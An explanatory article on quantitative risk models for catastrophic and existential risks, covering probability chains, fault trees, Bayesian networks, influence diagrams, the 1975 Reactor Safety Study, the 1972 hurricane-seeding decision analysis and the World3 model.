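# Quantitative world models in existential risk research and their record in supporting decisions

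## What these models are and how they can inform a decision

A quantitative world model is an explicit, numerical description of how parts of the world affect one another. Catastrophic risk researchers build these models to estimate how likely a disaster is, to work out what would have to happen first, and to advise governments, companies and philanthropic funders on what to do about it. Many of the techniques came from engineering, especially the safety analysis of nuclear reactors, and analysts have since applied them to pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Machine learning researchers use "world model" differently, to mean a neural network's internal representation of its surroundings.

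The worst of these disasters are existential risks, which Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines as those that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. The definition needs the word "premature" because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Authors also differ on how severe a catastrophe must be to count as existential. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a survey of the field's methods, include the collapse of civilisation, while other authors count only extinction. Two models can therefore give very different probabilities of "existential catastrophe"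 even when they make the same assumptions about the world.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most readers picture something much too small. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death or either world war. Some other writers use the term for smaller changes, on the scale of electricity.

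Decisions about a technology of that kind usually involve deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its possible futures are, or how much the various outcomes matter. An insurer pricing house fire coverage has an easier task because everyone accepts the same records of past fires and measures the losses in money.

### From a scenario to a model

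Most thinking about catastrophe starts as a story. Convergence Analysis, a research group, uses the claim that "bioengineering could lead to extinction" to show why a story is not enough. For extinction to follow, someone has to create a dangerous pathogen, the pathogen or its recipe has to get out, a pandemic has to follow and cause civilisation to collapse, and the survivors have to fail to recover. Any of these steps may fail to happen, and each offers a different place to intervene, from publication norms to seed banks. Writing the steps down also reveals routes that the story left out. A pathogen could escape in a laboratory accident without any publication or malicious user, so restrictions on publishing would do little to prevent it.

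A model's structure can provide all of this before anyone supplies a number. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) left their diagram without probabilities because they thought rigorous values would take much more research. They still claimed that the diagram could help people see where the uncertainties lie and which early events to watch for.

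Numbers make it easier to compare risks and the policies meant to reduce them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, observes that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to rank countermeasures, set thresholds or weigh one policy against another. For example, a description in words may not show whether a safeguard that halves a small risk does more good than one that slightly reduces a large risk. However, *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), a working paper, warns that a wrong or overconfident probability can lead to a worse outcome than no assessment at all, particularly when the number just restates what its author already believed.

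### Chains, trees and networks

The simplest quantified model is a chain. If a catastrophe requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

In an example with invented numbers, a worker at a laboratory catches a dangerous virus with probability 0.01 in any year. If that happens, the virus escapes the building with probability 0.1, and if it escapes, it causes a pandemic with probability 0.1. Multiplying the three gives a 0.0001 probability of a pandemic by this route each year, or 1 in 10,000. Every factor after the first is a conditional probability. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of the three events will usually give the wrong answer, because the events in such a chain tend to occur together.

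People agree on the rule but can disagree widely about what goes into it. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier, of the chance that gain-of-function research on influenza (research that gives the virus new abilities) would cause a global pandemic. Both estimates used the same simple chain, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

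A fault tree models a catastrophe that can happen in several ways. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it, connecting them with AND and OR gates. An AND gate requires all of its events to occur, so if they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate requires at least one, which for two independent events with probabilities p and q has probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), or about p + q when both are small. For example, if a plant has two backup generators that each fail to start one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000.

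Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as the loss of outside power. It branches at each point where a safety system or an operator may succeed or fail, until every branch ends in an outcome. If the plant loses outside power once in ten years, both generators fail with probability 0.0001, and the operators fail to restore power in time with probability 0.2, then that branch ends in damage about twice in a million years. The fault tree supplies one of these branch probabilities. Engineers use the two together to estimate the frequency and severity of accidents, a practice called probabilistic risk assessment.

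If both generators are in the same basement, a flood will stop them both. If the probability of a flood at the moment of need is one in a thousand, the chance of a double failure rises about elevenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and almost all of it comes from the flood. An analyst who thinks of the flood can add it to a fault tree by hand, but a tree with many such shared causes soon becomes unmanageable.

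Bayesian networks represent this kind of dependence better. A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow marks a dependence. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In this example, "flood" would have an arrow to each generator. An analyst can also use the network to reason backward from evidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after an observation. Before anything is observed, the second generator has about a 1.1% chance of failing. Once the first has failed, a flood is much more likely, and the second generator's chance of failing rises to 10%.

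Beard and colleagues cite a demonstration that every fault tree has a corresponding Bayesian network, so moving to the richer form loses nothing in principle. But modellers must specify conditional probabilities for each node, and a yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 of them. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated values from experts among the method's main limits. The 2020 survey rated Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour and for handling uncertainty but below them for ease of use, and it found no direct applications of Bayesian networks to existential risk.

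None of these diagrams contains a choice. An influence diagram does: it is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the decisions that someone can make and for the value of the outcomes. (Rowe and Beard use the same name for a looser sketch of which parts of a system affect which, without quantities. The decision analyst's meaning is the one that matters for advice.)

### Where the probabilities come from

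Generators have maintenance logs, but no comparable record exists for the end of civilisation. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, lists three obstacles: some hazards are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some arise from several trends that interact. Even for hazards that recur, the record can mislead. Rowe and Beard give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.004 a year, which has about a two in three chance of not appearing in a hundred years of data.

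The probabilities in these models are mostly degrees of belief. Bostrom describes the relevant sense as the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. Real observers fall short of that ideal, so researchers have developed structured procedures for collecting and combining experts' estimates, known as expert elicitation, to reduce errors. In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, the organiser first asks the experts questions whose answers are known or can be found out, then gives more weight to those who did well. The Delphi method works in rounds. The experts answer, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary with reasons, those with outlying estimates explain them, and everyone may revise. A newer protocol called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts argue directly and then takes their final estimates in private, with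 no pressure to agree.

Cooke's method has often outperformed plain averaging in other fields. It is weaker for existential risk because nobody can test an expert on past extinctions, and it is unclear whether skill at forecasting the next year carries over to the next fifty. Even the Good Judgement Project's "superforecasters", chosen for their accuracy on world events, did markedly worse on questions about events more than a year away. Many authors use no formal procedure at all. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an argument. These included every source on AI.

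The same survey points out that when analysts combine expert opinions, the result can depend on whether they aggregate before or after multiplying. For example, three experts might estimate the probability that a dangerous technology arrives and the probability of disaster if it does, giving the pairs 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. The median of each answer is 0.5, and multiplying the medians gives 0.25. Multiplying each expert's two answers first gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09, so the first method's estimate is nearly three times the second's.

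When inputs are uncertain, analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every input from the range the analyst thinks plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results instead of a single figure. Multiplying all the low ends together for a lower bound and all the high ends for an upper one is a common mistake that gives far too wide a range. If each of three independent inputs has a 5% chance of falling below its low end, all three do so at once only one time in 8,000. Simulation avoids this mistake, but it does not improve the ranges the analyst puts in.

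### A decision worked through

Suppose an authority must decide whether to install a safeguard against misuse of a dangerous capability that some future technology may have. The safeguard costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000 in the same units. The capability arrives with probability 0.3. If it arrives, the probability of catastrophe is 0.10 without the safeguard and 0.06 with it. If it does not arrive, there is no catastrophe.

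The influence diagram has four nodes: the decision, the arrival of the capability, the catastrophe and the total cost. The decision and the arrival both affect the probability of the catastrophe, so an arrow runs from each of them to the catastrophe. Arrows also run from the decision and the catastrophe to the total cost.

| | Cost if the capability arrives (0.3) | Cost if it does not (0.7) | Expected cost |
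|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Safeguard | 10 + 0.06 × 1,000 = 70 | 10 | 28 |

The authority should install the safeguard, but by a margin of only 2. The natural next step is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see which of them change the result and, more importantly, the recommended choice. With arrival probability p, the safeguard saves p × 0.04 × 1,000 = 40p and costs 10, so it is worth installing only if p is above 0.25. The choice also changes if the catastrophe would cost less than about 833, or if the safeguard costs more than 12.

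The recommendation is most sensitive to the two probabilities of catastrophe. With the other inputs fixed, the safeguard stops being worthwhile if the risk with it is 0.067 instead of 0.06, or if the risk without it is 0.093 instead of 0.10. The recommendation is therefore more sensitive to small errors about how well the safeguard works than to small errors about whether the capability is coming, although the second question may provoke livelier debate. Errors of the first kind are hard to rule out when the safeguard is untried.

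In a Monte Carlo run, the authority could draw the arrival probability from a range of 0.1 to 0.5, with all values equally likely. The average is still 0.3, and the expected costs are still 30 without the safeguard and 28 with it. But the safeguard is cheaper in only 62.5% of the draws, and an adviser who reported only the averages would hide that it is more expensive in the other 37.5%.

If the authority could wait to find out whether the capability arrives, the diagram would gain an arrow from arrival to the decision. The authority would then install the safeguard only if the capability arrived, expecting to pay 70, and would otherwise pay nothing. Its expected cost would be 0.3 × 70 = 21, which is 7 less than the 28 it expects without waiting. This saving is the value of information, the most the authority should pay to learn, before deciding, whether the capability will arrive.

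Real forecasts are never perfect. Suppose a study gives a warning in 80% of the cases where the capability is coming and a false alarm in 20% of the cases where it isn't. After a warning, the probability of arrival is 0.63 by Bayes' rule, and the authority installs the safeguard. Without a warning, the probability drops to about 0.10, and the authority does not install it. The expected cost is then 24.2, which makes the study worth 3.8, a little over half the value of perfect foresight. A study that could only settle whether the arrival probability is 0.3 or 0.5 would be worth nothing to this authority, however well done, because the authority would install the safeguard in either case.

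All of this assumes that the authority accepts the numbers. Under deep uncertainty, the parties may reject them. Some methods work without agreed probabilities by looking for a choice with small regret across many futures. Regret is the gap between the choice's result and the best result available in whichever future occurs. The four-node diagram may also be wrong, a possibility called model uncertainty.

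### Accuracy and use

The example shows that a more accurate model is not always more useful for a decision. If the true probability of arrival is 0.6, a model's estimate of 0.3 is half the true value but still leads to the right choice. If the true probability is 0.26, an estimate of 0.24 is nearly exact but leads to the wrong choice, although the loss is only 0.4 because the true probability is so close to the threshold.

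How accurate a probability must be depends on its use, and Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses. Prediction, such as setting an insurance premium or comparing costs with benefits, requires a figure close to the truth. Prioritisation requires only a correct ranking, so a government choosing between two dangers can manage with knowing which is more likely. Coordination requires the least accuracy, since a placeholder or an agreed upper bound may be enough to let different groups get on with their work, or to convince people who insist on a number that the subject deserves attention.

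Beard, Rowe and Fox also distinguish between claims used "in context", to direct resources toward reducing a risk, and claims used "out of context", for other purposes. Their best example is the economist Nicholas Stern's widely cited 2007 figure for the chance of human extinction. By their account, he produced it to give the highest discount rate he thought could be justified, not to estimate the actual chance of extinction. The figure therefore cannot support a plan for preventing extinction. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, a 2020 exchange with the risk analyst Seth Baum, they again argue that the right kind of probability claim depends on its context.

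Baum had gone further. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, which summarises his side of the exchange, says that quantifying a risk arguably matters only when the number affects a decision. An action that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking however large or small the risk is, so the decision doesn't require a model. He adds that decision-makers often care less about the figures than about the analysis behind them. That seems right, and it makes it harder to tell whether a model was useful, because an official may learn a great deal from a model's diagram without ever citing its result.

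Three questions help to establish whether a model was used in a decision. The first is whether it was built for a particular decision, with an identifiable person who had to choose and a list of options. Many models of catastrophe have neither and were published in the hope that readers would find an application. The second is whether the decision-makers cited it. Documents can usually settle this, but people may cite a model that had no influence on them. The third is whether it changed the choice. Answering this requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise, such as earlier drafts or the positions officials took before they saw the results. If a model favours a safeguard, an authority that was about to refuse it gains the difference between the estimated losses with and without it, while one that had already ordered it gains nothing.

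The remaining question, whether the choice turned out better than the alternative would have, can rarely be answered for events that have not happened. In the example, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3% without the safeguard and 1.8% with it, so catastrophe is unlikely either way. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the safeguard works as modelled and that it does nothing. If the authority installs it and the period of danger passes without a catastrophe, the observer's probability that it works should rise only from 50% to 50.3%. Telling the two rates apart by counting outcomes, at the standards usual for a clinical trial, would take roughly 2,500 independent cases with the safeguard and as many without. For a global catastrophe there is only one case, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice.

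Assessing a risk may also change it, as Beard and colleagues note, because people who take a threat seriously try harder to prevent it. They therefore assume that most estimates describe a world where prevention efforts stay about the same. If a government acts on a model's prediction of disaster and no disaster follows, the record will look the same as it would after a false alarm.

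## Reactor safety and decision analysis, 1960s to 1990s

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tried to estimate how often a reactor would have a major accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the results. One estimate implied that a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents every year. Another, which combined judgment with failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, put the annual probability for one reactor between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

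The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents in 1972, using fault trees and event trees. These drew on methods that the US military and space programmes had developed over the previous decade. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* that year. It is often known by its report number, WASH-1400. By then, US commercial reactors of the kind the study covered had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. That record was compatible with a true rate as high as one melt in every 70 reactor-years, so experience alone could not show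 that the plants were safe.

### From a power cut to a release

A reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down. If nothing removes the heat, the cooling water boils away and the core melts. Rasmussen's team listed the events that could start such an accident, mainly breaks in the cooling system and "transients", meaning disturbances that force a shutdown. For each event, they drew an event tree showing the safety systems in the order they would be needed.

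The team then used fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail. Emergency equipment needs alternating current to run and direct current to control it, so the tree joins the two losses with an OR gate. Alternating current is lost only if the grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so an AND gate joins those two failures. The team worked downward until they reached pumps, valves and switches with known failure rates, many of which came from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants.

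A system's chance of failing depends on what has already gone wrong, so the team could not use one failure probability per system throughout the analysis. They removed branches in which electric pumps kept working without electricity, and drew several versions of some fault trees for different circumstances. The following sequence for a pressurised-water reactor begins with the loss of power from the grid.

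| Step | Probability | Frequency so far, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.2 a year | 0.2 |
| The auxiliary feedwater system, a backup for removing heat, fails | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| Grid power does not return within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
| Power returns too late to run the systems that protect the containment building | 0.5 | 0.000003 |
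| Pressure ruptures the building and radioactivity escapes | 0.6 | 0.0000018 |

This sequence therefore ends in a large release about twice in a million reactor-years. With grid power, the auxiliary feedwater system would fail only 4 times in 100,000 demands. If the grid failed, some of the system's pumps relied on diesel generators, and the plant under study shared one diesel with a neighbouring reactor. That diesel could serve only one of the two reactors, so losing the grid nearly quadrupled the chance that the feedwater system would fail.

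The team combined all the sequences and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (one in 4,000 to one in 100,000). For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980, the central estimate meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The team thought most melts would do little harm outside the plant and only about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people soon afterwards.

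Some details were more surprising than the total. Small breaks, equivalent to a hole half an inch to two inches wide, contributed most to the total for the pressurised-water reactor. In the model, they caused about seven times as many core melts as breaks wider than six inches. The team also found a weakness in a pair of valves that kept high-pressure water out of a low-pressure pipe. If one valve stuck open, nobody would notice until the second failed too, and the water would then escape through a building outside the containment. Testing each valve separately every month would make this accident about 20 times less likely.

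### The dispute over the uncertainty

The executive summary's comparisons of reactors with other dangers attracted most of the attention, and few readers got as far as the material on valves. According to the summary, people living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, against 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. The 100 reactors together were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove reactor safety through such comparisons. The AEC had also told Congress that the study would inform its recommendations on renewing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Congress renewed the act two months after the final report appeared, though the timing does not prove that the study changed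 any votes.

Representative Morris Udall complained about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. But they could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and they were certain that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

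The reviewers had found some errors that overstated the risk and others that understated it. The study gave too little weight to the ability of operators to improvise, as those at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. It also dealt poorly with shared causes of failure, and the reviewers did not accept its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. The statistics were weak and the text was so hard to follow that outsiders could not check many of the calculations.

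The range for each component's failure rate typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and the team combined these ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. When an analyst adds up many sequences with independent errors, overestimates in some offset underestimates in others, and the total looks more certain than its parts. An error that affects every sequence, such as a wrong assumption about how operators behave, does not cancel out.

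One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. Rasmussen's team had pointed to almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation without an accident affecting the public, which suggested a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Lowering the estimate further, to 1 in 20,000, depended on the model.

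The industry thought the study too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended earlier work by the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12. But it agreed with the Lewis Committee that the error bars were too small, and estimated that they were too small by a factor of 13.

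The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the review in January of that year. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Staff could no longer use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision, but they could still use them to compare designs and requirements, with the reviewers' criticisms in mind. In Rowe and Beard's terms, the Commission still allowed the model to be used for prioritisation, but not for prediction. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

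### Three Mile Island and the rules that followed

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant poured out. The operators did not realise the valve was open. They thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

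The accident combined a transient, a small loss of coolant and human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important, so their study had been a good guide to where the danger lay. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these factors.

The study had done less well on how people behave. The human errors in its fault trees were mostly failures to carry out a required step, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the situation and interfered with a system that was working. The study had also used one plant to represent all pressurised-water reactors, but Three Mile Island had a different manufacturer's design. Some of its assumptions were too cautious. Because nobody could calculate a partial melt with confidence, the team had assumed that any melting would become complete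 and that the molten core would break through the reactor vessel, but the vessel at Three Mile Island held.

By 1979 US commercial reactors had accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%, rising to about 10% at the top of the stated range. One accident makes the higher rates more plausible, though it cannot refute a probability of 2%. It also makes the industry's factor of 12 hard to believe, at least for core melts.

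The NRC then began to build risk assessment into its rules. In 1981 it ordered some plants to test the kind of paired valves that Rasmussen's team had worried about. In 1986 it adopted safety goals, including one that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents. A 1988 rule required every plant to be able to cope for a specified time with neither grid power nor its emergency generators, the situation in the table above. That year the NRC also asked each operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most used a probabilistic assessment.

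The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also answered the complaint about checking by ordering a peer review of a draft study it released in 1989, which covered five plants and updated and extended the 1975 work. It ordered the review because the results would play a significant part in its policy on severe accidents. In a 1995 policy statement, the Commission called for wider use of probabilistic assessment throughout its regulation, as a complement to traditional engineering rules. Two of its directors later called the method one of the agency's most powerful tools, in a foreword to a history of the 1975 study.

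The valve orders and the 1988 rule are good evidence that the models changed decisions. In both cases, analysts identified a specific way a disaster could happen, and the regulator required operators to address it. Neither decision depended on the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years being exact.

### The later record

Nuclear power is one of the few fields in which a predicted frequency of catastrophe can be compared with a long operating record. By the mid-2020s the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the 1975 estimate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years would imply about one. Three accidents had destroyed or badly damaged the cores of five large reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If the 1975 estimate were correct, the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about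 8%. The top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, would imply about five accidents.

The comparison is rough because the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with little resemblance to the plants in the study. Plants also changed over those decades, partly in response to accidents and to the assessments themselves, and the study had warned against projecting its figure onto the reactors of 2000. US reactors alone had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the 1975 figure gives a 22% chance of at least one over that many reactor-years. The central estimate seems to have been somewhat optimistic for the world as a whole, but the record does not rule it out for the plants the study covered.

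Fukushima shows more clearly where the model was weak. An earthquake cut the grid connection, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. The plant lost the power it needed to cool three reactors and did not get it back in time. In the table, that combination is rare because a small probability of backup failure is multiplied by a modest probability of slow repair. A large tsunami makes both failures close to certain. The 1975 study had considered tidal waves and high water at coastal plants, but assessed the risk as negligible because plants had to be designed for the largest waves expected. The trees could represent a flood, but their results depended on someone correctly judging how large a flood was possible.

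### Decision analysis at SRI

Rasmussen's team declined to judge what level of risk was acceptable, and thought a broader part of society should decide. The event tree came from the decision tree, a diagram that businesses used to trace what might follow from each option, but the team's trees had no branches for choices. Meanwhile, researchers in California were developing a method that started with the decision to be made.

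Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, coined the name "decision analysis" in the mid-1960s. He and James Matheson developed it into a consulting practice at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI). They began with the decision-maker's options and values and built a model without probabilities to see which uncertain quantities made a difference. They then asked experts for probabilities for those quantities and calculated which option was best. Finally, they calculated the value of information. This order saved effort because they did not have to interview experts about quantities that could not change the choice.

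Decision trees were awkward for large problems, because ten yes-or-no uncertainties in a row produce 1,024 end points, far too many for a client to read. In the mid-1970s Howard, Matheson and their colleagues at SRI devised the influence diagram while working on computer aids for decision analysis under a US defence research contract. An influence diagram represents the same ten uncertainties with only ten nodes, and a client who knew no probability theory could check whether the arrows between them made sense. Howard and Matheson described the method in a 1981 paper, and in 1986 Ross Shachter published a procedure for solving the diagrams without first turning them back into trees.

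### Whether to seed a hurricane

The best-known early application of decision analysis came before the influence diagram. The US government's Project Stormfury had been dropping silver iodide into hurricanes to freeze some of their water, hoping that the heat released would widen the eye and slow the winds. In August 1969 its aircraft seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days, and the peak winds then fell by 31% and 15%, respectively. The project worked far out at sea and did not seed storms likely to reach land soon. The weather agency asked SRI whether to change that restriction.

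Howard, Matheson and Warner North published the analysis in *Science* in 1972 as *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes*. It covered the immediate choice of whether to seed a severe hurricane heading for the coast, and the underlying policy questions of whether to allow such seeding at all and how much to spend on further experiments.

After Hurricane Debbie, they assigned a probability of 0.49 to seeding weakening hurricanes on average, 0.49 to it having no effect, and 0.02 to it strengthening them. Hurricanes also change a great deal on their own, so a storm might strengthen after seeding even if the seeding helped. For a representative hurricane, the chance of a marked increase in wind speed before landfall was 26% without seeding and 18% with it. Damage rises steeply with wind speed, and the expected property loss was $116 million without seeding and about $94 million with it.

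People whose homes are destroyed by a seeded hurricane may blame the government, even if the storm would have grown anyway. The analysts therefore added a "responsibility cost" to the outcomes in which a seeded storm failed to weaken. This raised the expected loss from seeding to about $111 million and removed most of its advantage over not seeding. The recommendation then depended more on how much weight officials gave to legal and political blame than on meteorology.

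Howard and his co-authors still concluded that the government should permit seeding in an emergency and encourage more experiments. The government did not adopt emergency seeding. Stormfury seeded only one more hurricane, Ginger in 1971, and ended in 1983. By then researchers had learned that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work well, and that unseeded storms go through the same changes that had looked promising in Debbie.

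The study had a client, a list of options and a clear recommendation, but it did not change the client's decision. Its prediction was only moderately wrong, since it considered seeding as likely to do nothing as to help. Following the advice would probably have done little physical harm but exposed the government to the blame that the analysts had tried to put a monetary value on. The recommendation to experiment further has held up better, because further research on hurricanes settled the question of whether seeding works.

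### What made these models usable

Reactor engineers could analyze a plant component by component. They knew what each valve was for, and could learn about reactor valves from the failures of similar valves in chemical plants. They also had dozens of comparable plants, so a weakness in one was a reason to inspect the others, and minor faults provided evidence long before a core melted. The NRC could require a new test or a better power supply, and could send back a poor analysis. The hurricane analysts had a client with real authority, but only a handful of seeded storms to study and no settled account of how seeding worked.

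When a technology is unprecedented, analysts lack much of the knowledge of its components. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can largely specify in advance how a system will fail, an assumption that fits AI systems in open-ended settings poorly. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that historical data are scarce and that developers have no complete blueprint of a system whose internal structure comes from training. Analysts who adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI therefore have to rely more on judgment.

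Decisions about existential risk are only partly repeatable. A laboratory may decide many times whether to release a new system and can learn from small failures, but nobody can repeat a decision that ends in extinction. There may also be no regulator with the power to demand revisions, although a legislature can create one before the first disaster.

Even the industries with the best data do not rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combined probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a design must meet however unlikely the accident seems. US reactors had to have emergency cooling whatever accident probability Rasmussen's team estimated, so an error in the estimate did not leave a plant without it. Comparable guarantees are much harder to give for an AI system whose developers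 cannot fully explain how it works.

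## Planning without agreed probabilities, 1972 to the 2010s

Reactor analysts could look up how often a valve stuck, but nobody had comparable records for judging whether population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. The Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, scientists and officials, took that question to modellers in 1970. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sketched a simulation of the whole world for the group, and a team there under Dennis Meadows then built a larger one, World3. *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, presented World3's results and sold millions of copies.

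World3 contains no probabilities. Its equations simulate the world in small time steps from 1900 to 2100 and track stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, such as population, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and the remaining minerals and fuels. Flows such as births, deaths, investment and extraction raise or lower the stocks. A feedback loop arises when a stock affects its own flows. For example, factories produce goods, some of which are used to build more factories, so industry grows. Other loops work against growth, often after a delay. Pollution takes years to harm crops and shorten lives, so the population can rise well beyond what the land can support before anything slows it.

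The book's best-known result depends mainly on one feedback loop. In the model, three units of industrial capital produce one unit of output a year, and capital wears out in about 14 years. The share of capital that has to go into extracting resources instead of making goods is 5% while at least 60% of the original resources remain, 20% when 40% remain, and 50% when 30% remain. If industry has 100 units of capital, plentiful resources and a reinvestment rate of 30%, it produces 31.7 units a year, reinvests 9.5 and loses 7.1 to wear, so it grows. When only 30% of the resources remain, the same capital produces 16.7 units and industry reinvests 5, which is less than it loses to wear. Industry then shrinks, farms get less fertiliser and machinery, and deaths rise.

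In the "standard run", which continued the historical relationships, this decline began early in the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology postponed the collapse but did not prevent it before 2100. The model stayed stable only when the team also stopped the growth of population and capital. Policies that stabilized it if they began in 1975 were too late if they began in 2000. The authors said that their graphs showed tendencies, not dated forecasts. But they also called a sudden decline the "most probable result" of continuing present trends, although they had no method for estimating that probability.

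### The argument over technology

Robert Solow and other economists complained that World3 had no prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less, recyclers recover more and others look for substitutes. In the model, scarcity only made extraction more expensive. William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's earlier model in a 1973 paper, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, arguing that Forrester had not tested its relationships against evidence and had left out technical progress.

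A group at the University of Sussex reran the models, assuming that resource supply and pollution control technology kept improving by one or two per cent a year. This postponed the collapse indefinitely. Meadows's team replied that the critics had assumed their conclusion, because progress costs money, takes time and cannot overcome every physical limit.

The Sussex result was a useful sensitivity analysis. It showed that the forecast depended on the future rate of technical progress, which nobody could determine from the data available in 1973. Refining the equations for population or farmland would not have resolved that uncertainty.

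Later researchers compared the scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that three decades of data matched the standard run better than the book's technology or stabilisation scenarios. Gaya Herrington's comparison, published in 2021, found the closest match with two other runs. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, while in the other technology prevents the worst outcomes. Since all the scenarios show growth until around the end of the twentieth century, a good fit up to then is weak evidence about which future will follow. In the standard run, industrial output per person starts falling around 2015, but the world economy had shown no such lasting decline by the early 2020s. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted the model to recent data and still got a collapse, with later peaks. Because they refitted it after the original date had passed, their result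 can't confirm the original timing.

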